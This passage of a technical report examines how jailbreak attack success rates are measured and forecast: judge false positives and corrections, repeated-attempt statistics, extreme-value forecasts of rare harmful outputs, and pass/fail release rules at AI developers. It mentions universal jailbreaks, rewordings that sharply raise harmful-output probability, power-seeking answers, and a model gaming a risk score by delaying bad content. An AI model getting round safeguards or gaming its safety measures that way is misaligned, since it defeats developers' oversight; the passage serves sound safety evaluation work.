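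The denominator, TPR − FPR, causes more trouble. If the judge flags harmful responses only slightly more often than harmless ones, it is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures. On a balanced set, the denominator equals twice the judge's accuracy minus one. The average accuracy of 57% in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues therefore gives a difference of 14 points, which would turn a one-point error in the measured rate into a seven-point error in the corrected one. At the 53% accuracy in the caption, the same one-point error would become 17 points.

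Correcting with another system's error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. In the example of the two equally unsafe systems, applying the first system's error rates to the second gives a corrected attack success rate of $(0.60-0.16)/0.60$, or 73%. The false gap between the systems then grows from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case of this using exam questions instead of attacks. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: the difference between its TPR and FPR was 9 points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. Correcting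 each model's score with its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that the measured error rates do not apply to the responses being scored. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with eleven attacks and checked a group of judge models against human labels. The judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Across the whole benchmark, they flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack, which gives a true rate of −42%. Judges that flag 37.9% of safe responses, and a larger share of unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9% overall. Their false positive rate on the benchmark must have been much lower than in the labelled sample, perhaps because that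 sample contained more hard cases, as the one in the coin-flip audit did.

### False positives over many attempts

False positives are more dangerous than missed successes for a tester who reports ASR@n. If a model never complies, but the judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts applies with the false positive rate in place of $p$. The judge therefore wrongly counts a request as broken within 100 attempts 63% of the time. The hypothetical Model A, which complied 1% of the time, had the same ASR@100 with a perfect judge, so readers could not tell the two models apart from the published figure.

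| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Missed successes matter less as attempts increase. If a request succeeds 10% of the time and the judge catches only half of the successes, the measured ASR@1 is 5%, half the true rate. By 100 attempts, the measured rate is 99.4% and the true one is practically 100%. But if the judge misses every harmful response to a particular request, more attempts will not reveal the successes.

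The assumption of independent errors matters here. If a judge wrongly flags every response to one request in a hundred and makes no other mistakes, its false positive rate is still 1%, but it adds only one percentage point to the success rate however many attempts the tester makes. Biroli's data lie between these extremes. On the 20 requests that were hardest to break, only 2 of the 97 labelled responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, and Biroli estimates that Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to such requests. At that rate, if errors are independent, a request that never draws a harmful response has a 76% chance of counting as broken within 100 attempts. After 10,000 attempts per request, Granite counted all 400 requests as broken and HarmBench's classifier counted 395. For 39 requests, the two judges never flagged the same response.

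A judge accurate enough to avoid this problem would be hard to validate. To keep the chance of a false breach below 5% over 100 independent attempts, its false positive rate must be no higher than about 0.05%. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would require people to label nearly 6,000 harmless responses without finding one false positive.

### What a tester can do

The most direct remedy is to have a person read every response that the judge flags, as Hughes and colleagues did for their Best-of-N curve. This is often practical, since if a model never complies in 10,000 attempts, a judge with a 1% false positive rate flags only about 100 responses. Reading only flagged responses doesn't catch successes the judge missed, so the tester should also label a random sample of the unflagged ones. Human labellers also make mistakes. When Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 labelling assignments,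 they agreed with the outside annotators on 95% of the verdicts.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the share in their labelled set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 13 is harmful. The calculation fails for requests whose responses the judge consistently mislabels. On Biroli's hardest requests, where each flagged response has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 13 is harmful would be only 23%. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak applies the same idea more strictly by requiring success on at least 54 of 72 different requests. A judge with a 2.3% false positive rate would almost never mark 54 harmless responses as successes by chance.

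A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-judge panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. As with repeated attempts on one request, the calculation divides nine by $1+8\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the average correlation between the judges' errors, here 0.39. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous, and using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. Neither result is specific to jailbreaks, but the audit's four judges also agreed almost unanimously on wrong verdicts for some requests. For Garak, a majority vote of three language models matched the referee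 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three did alone.

The voting rule also affects which errors remain. When Biroli required both judges to flag a response, precision rose to 88%, but the pair caught only 15% of the harmful responses that at least one of them had flagged. Franco's three-judge panel, which required two votes, produced too many false positives instead, because one member confirmed nearly everything.

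Other methods, such as the Rogan-Gladen estimator and prediction-powered inference, combine a small human-labelled sample with a large number of judge scores. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen responses out of 10,000 and find 4% harmful, while the judge flags 9% of those 200 and 8% of all 10,000. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more harm than the full set, so the estimate is lowered by the difference between the judge's two rates, one percentage point, from 4% to 3%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor, so a useless judge leaves the human result almost unchanged.

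Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested. In the biology case, it was the only one to put the right model clearly ahead, though it overstated the lead. But it needs new human labels for every model, and Lee and colleagues show that the simpler version of PPI++ is biased if the labelled responses contain a different share of positives from the test. The Rogan-Gladen estimator still works despite that difference, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a tester who can label a random sample of each model's responses, while a tester who has only an old set of labels has to assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

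For a well-defended model, it may be better to estimate the attack success rate from human labels alone, without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a fixed number of human labels gives a more precise estimate if used to calibrate a judge for the Rogan-Gladen estimator than if used to estimate the rate directly. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, calibration is never more precise when that accuracy is below about 85%. At 90% accuracy, it is more precise only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, the judge would have to be right more than 98% of the time for calibration to be more precise.

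Whichever method a tester uses, readers need enough information to check it. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's performance on each target system and each attack. Fiedler also asks whether the published rate is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether the models shared those labels, and which sources of error the confidence interval covers. For comparisons, Fiedler wants the difference in TPR − FPR between the models and its confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, correcting both models with the same error rates is risky, but an interval that includes zero does not prove it safe. In Fiedler's test with mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction still made one look clearly worse than the other.

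## From a small test to deployment: forecasting rare failures

Even with a perfect judge, a test covers only its own queries, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, while a popular model answers billions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a failure that only one prompt in a hundred million makes likely. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. A clean result on a small test is therefore weak evidence against such failures. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure are compatible with up to three million failures per billion queries.

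One remedy is to make the test larger and more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a new model in place of the old one. For several GPT-5 models, the method forecast how often each model would misbehave, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even a test of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

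*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast failures from a test in which none occurred. The method forecasts results for a larger number of different queries, whereas the Best-of-N forecasts cover more attempts at a fixed list of requests. A query is one exact prompt, so attackers can turn a single request into thousands of queries.

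### A line through the ten highest scores

Two queries that have never caused a failure can differ greatly in how close they come. One may fail once in 10,000 responses and another once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It is the per-attempt success probability $p$ for one particular wording. They measure it for every query in the test and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

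$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and one half gives 0.37. Scores can take any value, so a forecast on this scale never converts to a probability above 100%.

The method keeps only the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the one-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest for the one-in-100 query. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of all queries that score above $\psi$. The tester fits a straight line to the ten points by least squares:

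$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

To find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, the tester sets $S$ to $1/n$, solves for $\psi$ and converts back to a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

(The paper prints $b$ with the wrong sign in this step.) On such a line, every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same fraction. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 query has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten:

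| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

In this example, a tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that a billion queries would include one that fails almost half the time.

### Why the line should be straight

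The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, almost regardless of what is averaged. Similarly, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of only three families of distribution.

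One of these is the Gumbel family, for which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1-e^{-\epsilon}$, with $\epsilon = e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$. The constants $\mu$ and $\beta$ set the location and spread. Far out in the tail, $\epsilon$ is tiny and $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ almost equals $\epsilon$, so the logarithm of the chance is close to $-(x-\mu)/\beta$, which is a straight line in $x$. Each time $x$ rises by a fixed amount, about the same fraction of the remaining queries still exceed it.

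The theory does not determine which of the three families elicitation scores belong to. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. The loss is itself the negative logarithm of a probability, and searching through more queries resembles training for longer. This analogy is a reason to try the line but does not prove that it holds. Even within the Gumbel family, some tails bend slowly, including the normal distribution's, so a line that fits well between the one-in-100 and the one-in-1,000 query may be far off at one in a billion.

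### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the forecast tail to calculate three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

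A deployment whose worst query fails more often can still have fewer failures overall. Suppose two deployments each receive 10,000 queries, each sent once. In the first, one query fails 60% of the time and the rest never fail, so the expected number of failures is 0.6. In the second, every query fails 0.1% of the time, so the expected number is 10.

| Measure | One weak query | Every query slightly weak |
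|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 60% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 60% | 99.995% |

Aggregate risk matters most when one harmful answer could be catastrophic. If attackers share what works, behaviour frequency matters more, because others can reuse a query that reliably produces the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query often produced the harmful answer.

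### How well the forecasts did

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024. The researchers made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against the much larger set. Their baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to each whole test, so ordinary queries influenced the forecast as much as extreme ones.

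| Forecast | Line through ten scores: average error | Log-normal fit: average error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a forecast was typically off by a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. In a safety forecast, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time.

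The average error was a factor of 50, but most forecasts were much closer than that. The line came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A tester can't tell from the forecast whether it is one of these large misses.

Forecasts are more accurate with larger tests. Of the forecasts from 900 test queries to a deployment of 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten of the actual value. With only 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, forecasts from the line were no more accurate than those from the log-normal fit.

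These results depend on proxies for harmful output. For worst-query and aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. They could calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling responses, but the measure excludes every other way of giving the same answer. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a single keyword, given that the model had already written the start of the sentence. This measure is relevant mainly to attackers who can write the opening of the model's reply.

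They answered this objection with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would match the worst in the test gave an average error of a factor of 3. This task was easier than the main one because the probabilities were larger and the extrapolation shorter. A response can also contain the keyword without being useful, so even this experiment did not measure harm directly.

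The method also worked on behaviour that no attacker was trying to provoke. The researchers forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, using 100,000 different system prompts (the instructions a business gives a model before users start talking to it). The average error in worst-query risk was 0.06 powers of ten, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the bad answer the more likely one. In those cases, the errors were 0.19 for the method and 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

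### Measuring tiny probabilities cheaply

A fixed sentence was attractive because direct sampling requires so many responses. If a query produces a harmful response once in 10,000 times, a tester who samples 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of responses needed by using importance sampling, a standard way of estimating rare events.

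They first make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activations so that it refuses less often. They sample responses from the copy, and a judge marks the harmful ones. Each harmful response $x_i$ then counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

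Here $k$ is the number of responses, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and the original was 2,000 times less likely than the copy to produce each of those 100. The estimate is $\frac{100}{500}\times\frac{1}{2000}$, or one in 10,000. It is correct on average as long as the copy can produce everything the original can.

The copy must not be too different from the original, or a few responses with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or switch to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

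They also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each complied with 1.6% of the queries. Within 10,000 responses, the share of queries with at least one harmful response reached 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. For Olmo 3 7B, the most robust of the five models tested, it rose from 0.3% to 18%.

At such low probabilities, a judge's false positives can easily outnumber the real failures. Angell and colleagues acknowledge judge error as a limitation. They used StrongREJECT, which flagged mostly harmless responses in the coin-flip audit, although they counted only its two highest scores as failures.

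Their method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only the model's responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold of severity, and 10% of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, then one prompt in 10,000 passes the fourth. They tested the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting excessively long responses as failures. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often failures happen in real use.

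In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model without using an unsafe copy. They keep shifting effort towards half-written responses that look likely to become failures.

Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) both suggest that estimates that take less compute could replace the fixed sentence in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues also made a simpler forecast. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, and used 30% of these to predict the rest. If a share $F$ of the test queries has an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it is $1-F^n$.

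The predictions were close, but the task was easy. The split seems to have been random, so almost every query in the second group had paraphrases in the first. Also, if no test query exceeded the threshold, $F$ is 1 and the formula forecasts zero however large the deployment, which is why the straight line is needed.

### Ten points and a long extrapolation

Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but reaching that scale from a test of 1,000 means extending it by six powers of ten, and the ten points span only one.

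Small errors grow over that distance. In the earlier example, the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. If the fitted line put it at one in 32,000 instead, the forecast for a million queries would drop from 6.5% to 1.3%. At one in 3,200, it would rise to 20%.

The ten points also bias the forecast. The method treats the highest-scoring of 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,000 query, but on a logarithmic scale its true rarity averages about one in 1,800. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this makes the line too steep and the forecast too high on average, which fits the finding that only a third of the original forecasts were too low.

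Jones and colleagues accept that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test, and suggest checking the fit and adding error estimates. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets cut the typical error in behaviour frequency from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4. This shows how much of the error was due to chance, but a tester with only one small set can't average forecasts this way.

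### When deployment contains something new

Chance is the easier source of error to manage. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual and dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and fitting the same ten test points by another method would not reveal the dangerous kind.

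Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

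The comparison is harsh on the method, because the tests had only 44 prompts and each factor comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast did worst. In a separate analysis of one small model, using a similar measure, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. Still, the results suggest that the method can't be relied on to err on the safe side.

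They propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by fine-tuning it so that its highest scores fall closer to a straight line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this fine-tuning designed to alter the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error to about a third of its original value. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by delaying the bad content until later in the response.

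In all these experiments, the test and the simulated deployment used queries from the same pool. Real users may ask different things, especially when a new model can do more. Jones and colleagues hope that past traffic or a small beta test will be representative enough.

OpenAI's replay experiments offer some support. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live service. Without them, the largest error from using an older model's conversations would have been about a factor of 2.5. But these behaviours were common enough to count directly. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their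 rarest, most dangerous members.

Failures are even harder to forecast when attackers adapt. The attackers in the original experiments did not learn from refusals, and Jones and colleagues leave attackers who do for later work. An attacker may need to change very little. For one harmful question, an ordinary rewording raised the estimated elicitation probability on Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

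Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, refit the line as new queries arrive and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would catch a gradual drift towards more dangerous queries. It would miss a sudden new jailbreak, so the developer would still need red-teamers to search for one, though their search can also turn up failures too rare ever to occur in use.

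## How the figures enter a release decision

A developer that has measured or forecast how often a model fails must still decide whether that rate is low enough for release. Most of the main release rules describe the required level of safety in words and leave the company to set a numerical limit.

### What the release rules ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective July 8, 2026, promises safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These include red-teaming, bug bounties and classifiers "at least as robust as" the ones Anthropic first deployed in May 2025. The policy also recommends that every developer make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". It does not specify an attack success rate, number of attempts, confidence level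 or minimum accuracy for the judge.

Words like "robust" and "reliably" have no definite meaning until someone chooses a number of attempts, because the ranking of two classifiers can change with that number.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case for safety is strong enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company promises a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical requirements for capability tests with general ones, partly because specific methods can go out of date. Opus 4.5, for example, had a perfect score in computer use only until Gray Swan built a stronger attacker. But a company can keep up with new attacks and still use numbers if it sets the attacker, the number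 of attempts, the judge and the limit before it tests each release, and revises them for the next one.

The number of attempts also matters in the tests that decide which safeguards a model needs. If a test allows too few, it might underestimate a dangerous model and fail to trigger the stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page about the policy that some of its early capability evaluations lacked best-of-n sampling, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

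OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what this means, but the framework does not express them as a success rate or an attempt budget. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for not discussing what level of assurance would be enough, although the criticism concerns safeguards against misaligned models, not against jailbreaks. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

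Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for each company to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk and to make its safeguards robust enough against jailbreaking, but it doesn't specify how low the attack success rate must be. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and with a California law. This document is based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so in OpenAI's case, following the Code largely means following the company's own rules.

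FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, the basis of its leaderboard, comes closest to a numerical rule. The wording is no more exact than the others. It requires that no known or "readily discoverable" version of a set of common jailbreaks can "reliably" get harmful help from the model. But Timm and colleagues give these words a numerical meaning in their test:

| Element | FAR.AI's test |
|---|---|
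| Success rate | A jailbreak counts if it works on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests |
| Attempt budget | 1,500 fixed templates |
| Confidence level | 95% intervals around the number of jailbreaks found, but the standard sets no limit for them |
| Judge | Three automated scores that must all pass, with no minimum accuracy |

The three scores measure how fully a response complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. None measures whether the content is correct.

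A model that fails this test almost certainly has a serious weakness. A pass is much weaker evidence of security, because a template that works on 60% of requests doesn't count against the model and the test leaves out attackers who adapt. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the standard a floor, not a certificate of security, and suggests that governments could require it of the models they buy. The test is a sensible way to exclude weak models, but it can't establish that a model is safe enough for release.

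*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily their safeguards can be bypassed and how often they block harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, since the model's filters can differ between platforms.

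A company may publish little evidence for a release decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the reason, which was that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The passage gives no success rate, number of attempts or description of the standard. Outsiders can't tell from it whether testers found a universal jailbreak, whether a rate came out slightly too high, or how much improvement would end the pause. Holding back a product is costly, which makes the concern credible, but without such figures a later decision to release would be just as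 hard to check.

### The two errors of a pass/fail rule

Suppose a company sets a numerical rule that a model passes if none of 300 attempts succeeds. By the rule of three, a pass means a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the success probability per attempt. The rule can still let through a model that is less safe than the company intended (a false pass) or hold back one that is safe enough (a false fail).

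How often each error happens depends on the model's true success probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, the model passes with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. A model with $p$ = 1% passes 5% of the time, and one with $p$ = 0.1% passes 74% of the time. If the company considers 1% unacceptable and 0.1% acceptable, its false pass rate is 5% and its false fail rate is 26%.

Adding attempts to this rule reduces false passes but increases false fails. With 1,000 attempts, the 1% model would almost never pass, but the 0.1% model would fail 63% of the time. To reduce both errors, the company has to run a larger test and tolerate a few successes. Factories use the same method, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting some of them. In this case, allowing up to two successes in 630 attempts works well:

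| True success probability per attempt | Passes with no success in 300 | Passes with at most two in 630 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

The larger test has the same false pass rate for models with a 1% attack success rate, and it cuts the false fail rate for models at 0.1% from 26% to 3%. But it is more likely to pass models with rates in between, so a company that considers 0.5% unacceptable should not use it. A company using the test would also have to release a model after two breaches, which is hard to defend in public even when the statistics support it.

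Judge error can make a strict rule unworkable. If the judge has a false positive rate of 0.5% and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer passes a test of 300 responses with probability $0.995^{300}$, or 22%. Having a person read each flagged response before it counts solves this problem, and a safe model would have an average of 1.5 flagged responses per test.

Missed successes have the opposite effect. If the judge misses 24% of harmful responses, as FAR.AI's did in its validation sample, and attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time, the judge correctly flags only 0.76% of attempts. With every false positive removed, the model's chance of passing rises from 5% to 10%.

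### Running a failed test again

A company whose model has failed may be tempted to repeat the test, changing nothing, until the model passes. This is best-of-n sampling, so the formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also applies to the company's repeated tests. If the model has a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one pass in $k$ tests is $1-0.95^k$.

| Tests allowed | Chance that a 1% model passes at least once | Chance that a 0.5% model does |
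|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22% |
| 3 | 14% | 53% |
| 5 | 22% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% |

A reader who sees only the final clean test would put the upper limit at 1%, however many tests came before it. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. After a failure, an engineer might find a plausible fault in the judge, replace a few ambiguous requests or lower the temperature, and run the test again. Each change may be reasonable, but if engineers look for faults only after a failure, they will correct the errors that make the model look worse and leave those that make it look better.

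A second test is legitimate if the company counts the results of both. Suppose the first 300 attempts produce three successes and the next 300 produce none. The second test alone gives an upper limit of 1% on the attack success rate, but the two together give about 1.3%. The company can also plan for several tests from the start. Suppose it allows up to five and wants at most a 5% chance that a model with a 1% attack success rate ever passes. Each test can then have only about a 1% chance of passing that model, which requires 459 attempts without a success instead of 300.

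If the company has changed the model or its filters since the first test, the old failures describe an earlier version of the product, and a second test needs new requests and new attacks. Engineers usually repair a safeguard by training it on the prompts that got through, so reusing the same prompts would mainly measure whether that training worked. A filter could block all of them and still miss the same attack in slightly different words.

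### Matching the figure to the harm

No statistical rule can determine whether 1% is an acceptable rate. That depends on how often people will try and how much damage a success does:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate per attempt} \times \text{harm per success}$$

For frequent, minor harms, this formula is nearly all a developer needs. If people make ten million attempts a month to get help with petty fraud, 0.1% succeed, and each success costs a victim $5 on average, the expected harm is $50,000 a month. Halving the success rate prevents $25,000 of that harm a month. The developer should measure the ASR as a share of attempts, on a mix of requests that matches real use. A pass/fail verdict would be useless here because the model is certain to fail sometimes and one more success adds little harm.

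If a single breach could be catastrophic, the developer needs to estimate the chance that at least one attack succeeds across all the attempts attackers could realistically make. Suppose 20 attackers can make 500 attempts each, or 10,000 in total. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require a success rate of about one in a million per attempt. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three million independent attempts with no successes to demonstrate a rate that low. A realistic red-team test can't run that many, so the case for release has to rest on more than a measured success rate.

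Part of that case may be that one harmful answer is seldom enough to cause a catastrophe. Davies describes universal jailbreaks as dangerous because they support harmful processes that take many interactions with a model. If a weapons project needs 50 separate answers, an attacker who succeeds on 2% of attempts would need an average of 2,500 attempts, but only about 67 with a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time. For this kind of harm, the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is therefore more informative than the average success rate over single requests. The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a correct answer, which a beginner may not be able to do.

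| Harm the developer is worried about | Most useful figure |
|---|---|
| Frequent and minor | Share of attempts that succeed, on realistic traffic |
| One serious answer to one request | ASR@n, with $n$ set to a realistic number of attempts |
| A catastrophic project that needs many answers | Hours or dollars to find a universal jailbreak |

Severity also changes the limit. If a new model's answers would do ten times as much damage as the old model's, the same success rate and number of attempts give ten times the expected harm. A company could therefore rightly hold back a new model whose safeguards are as strong as those of a model already on sale. This may be what Amodei meant by a standard that rises with capability.

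### What limits the number of attempts

On a hosted service, the developer partly controls how many attempts an attacker can make. Anthropic's non-binding plan for its safeguards, published in October 2024, had four layers: controlling who has access, filtering prompts and responses as they appear, checking conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks. A test of only the model and its filters would leave out much of this protection.

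The effect of bans is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, avoids a ban and is back at the start. So the chance $q$ of succeeding before a ban is:

$$q = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}$$

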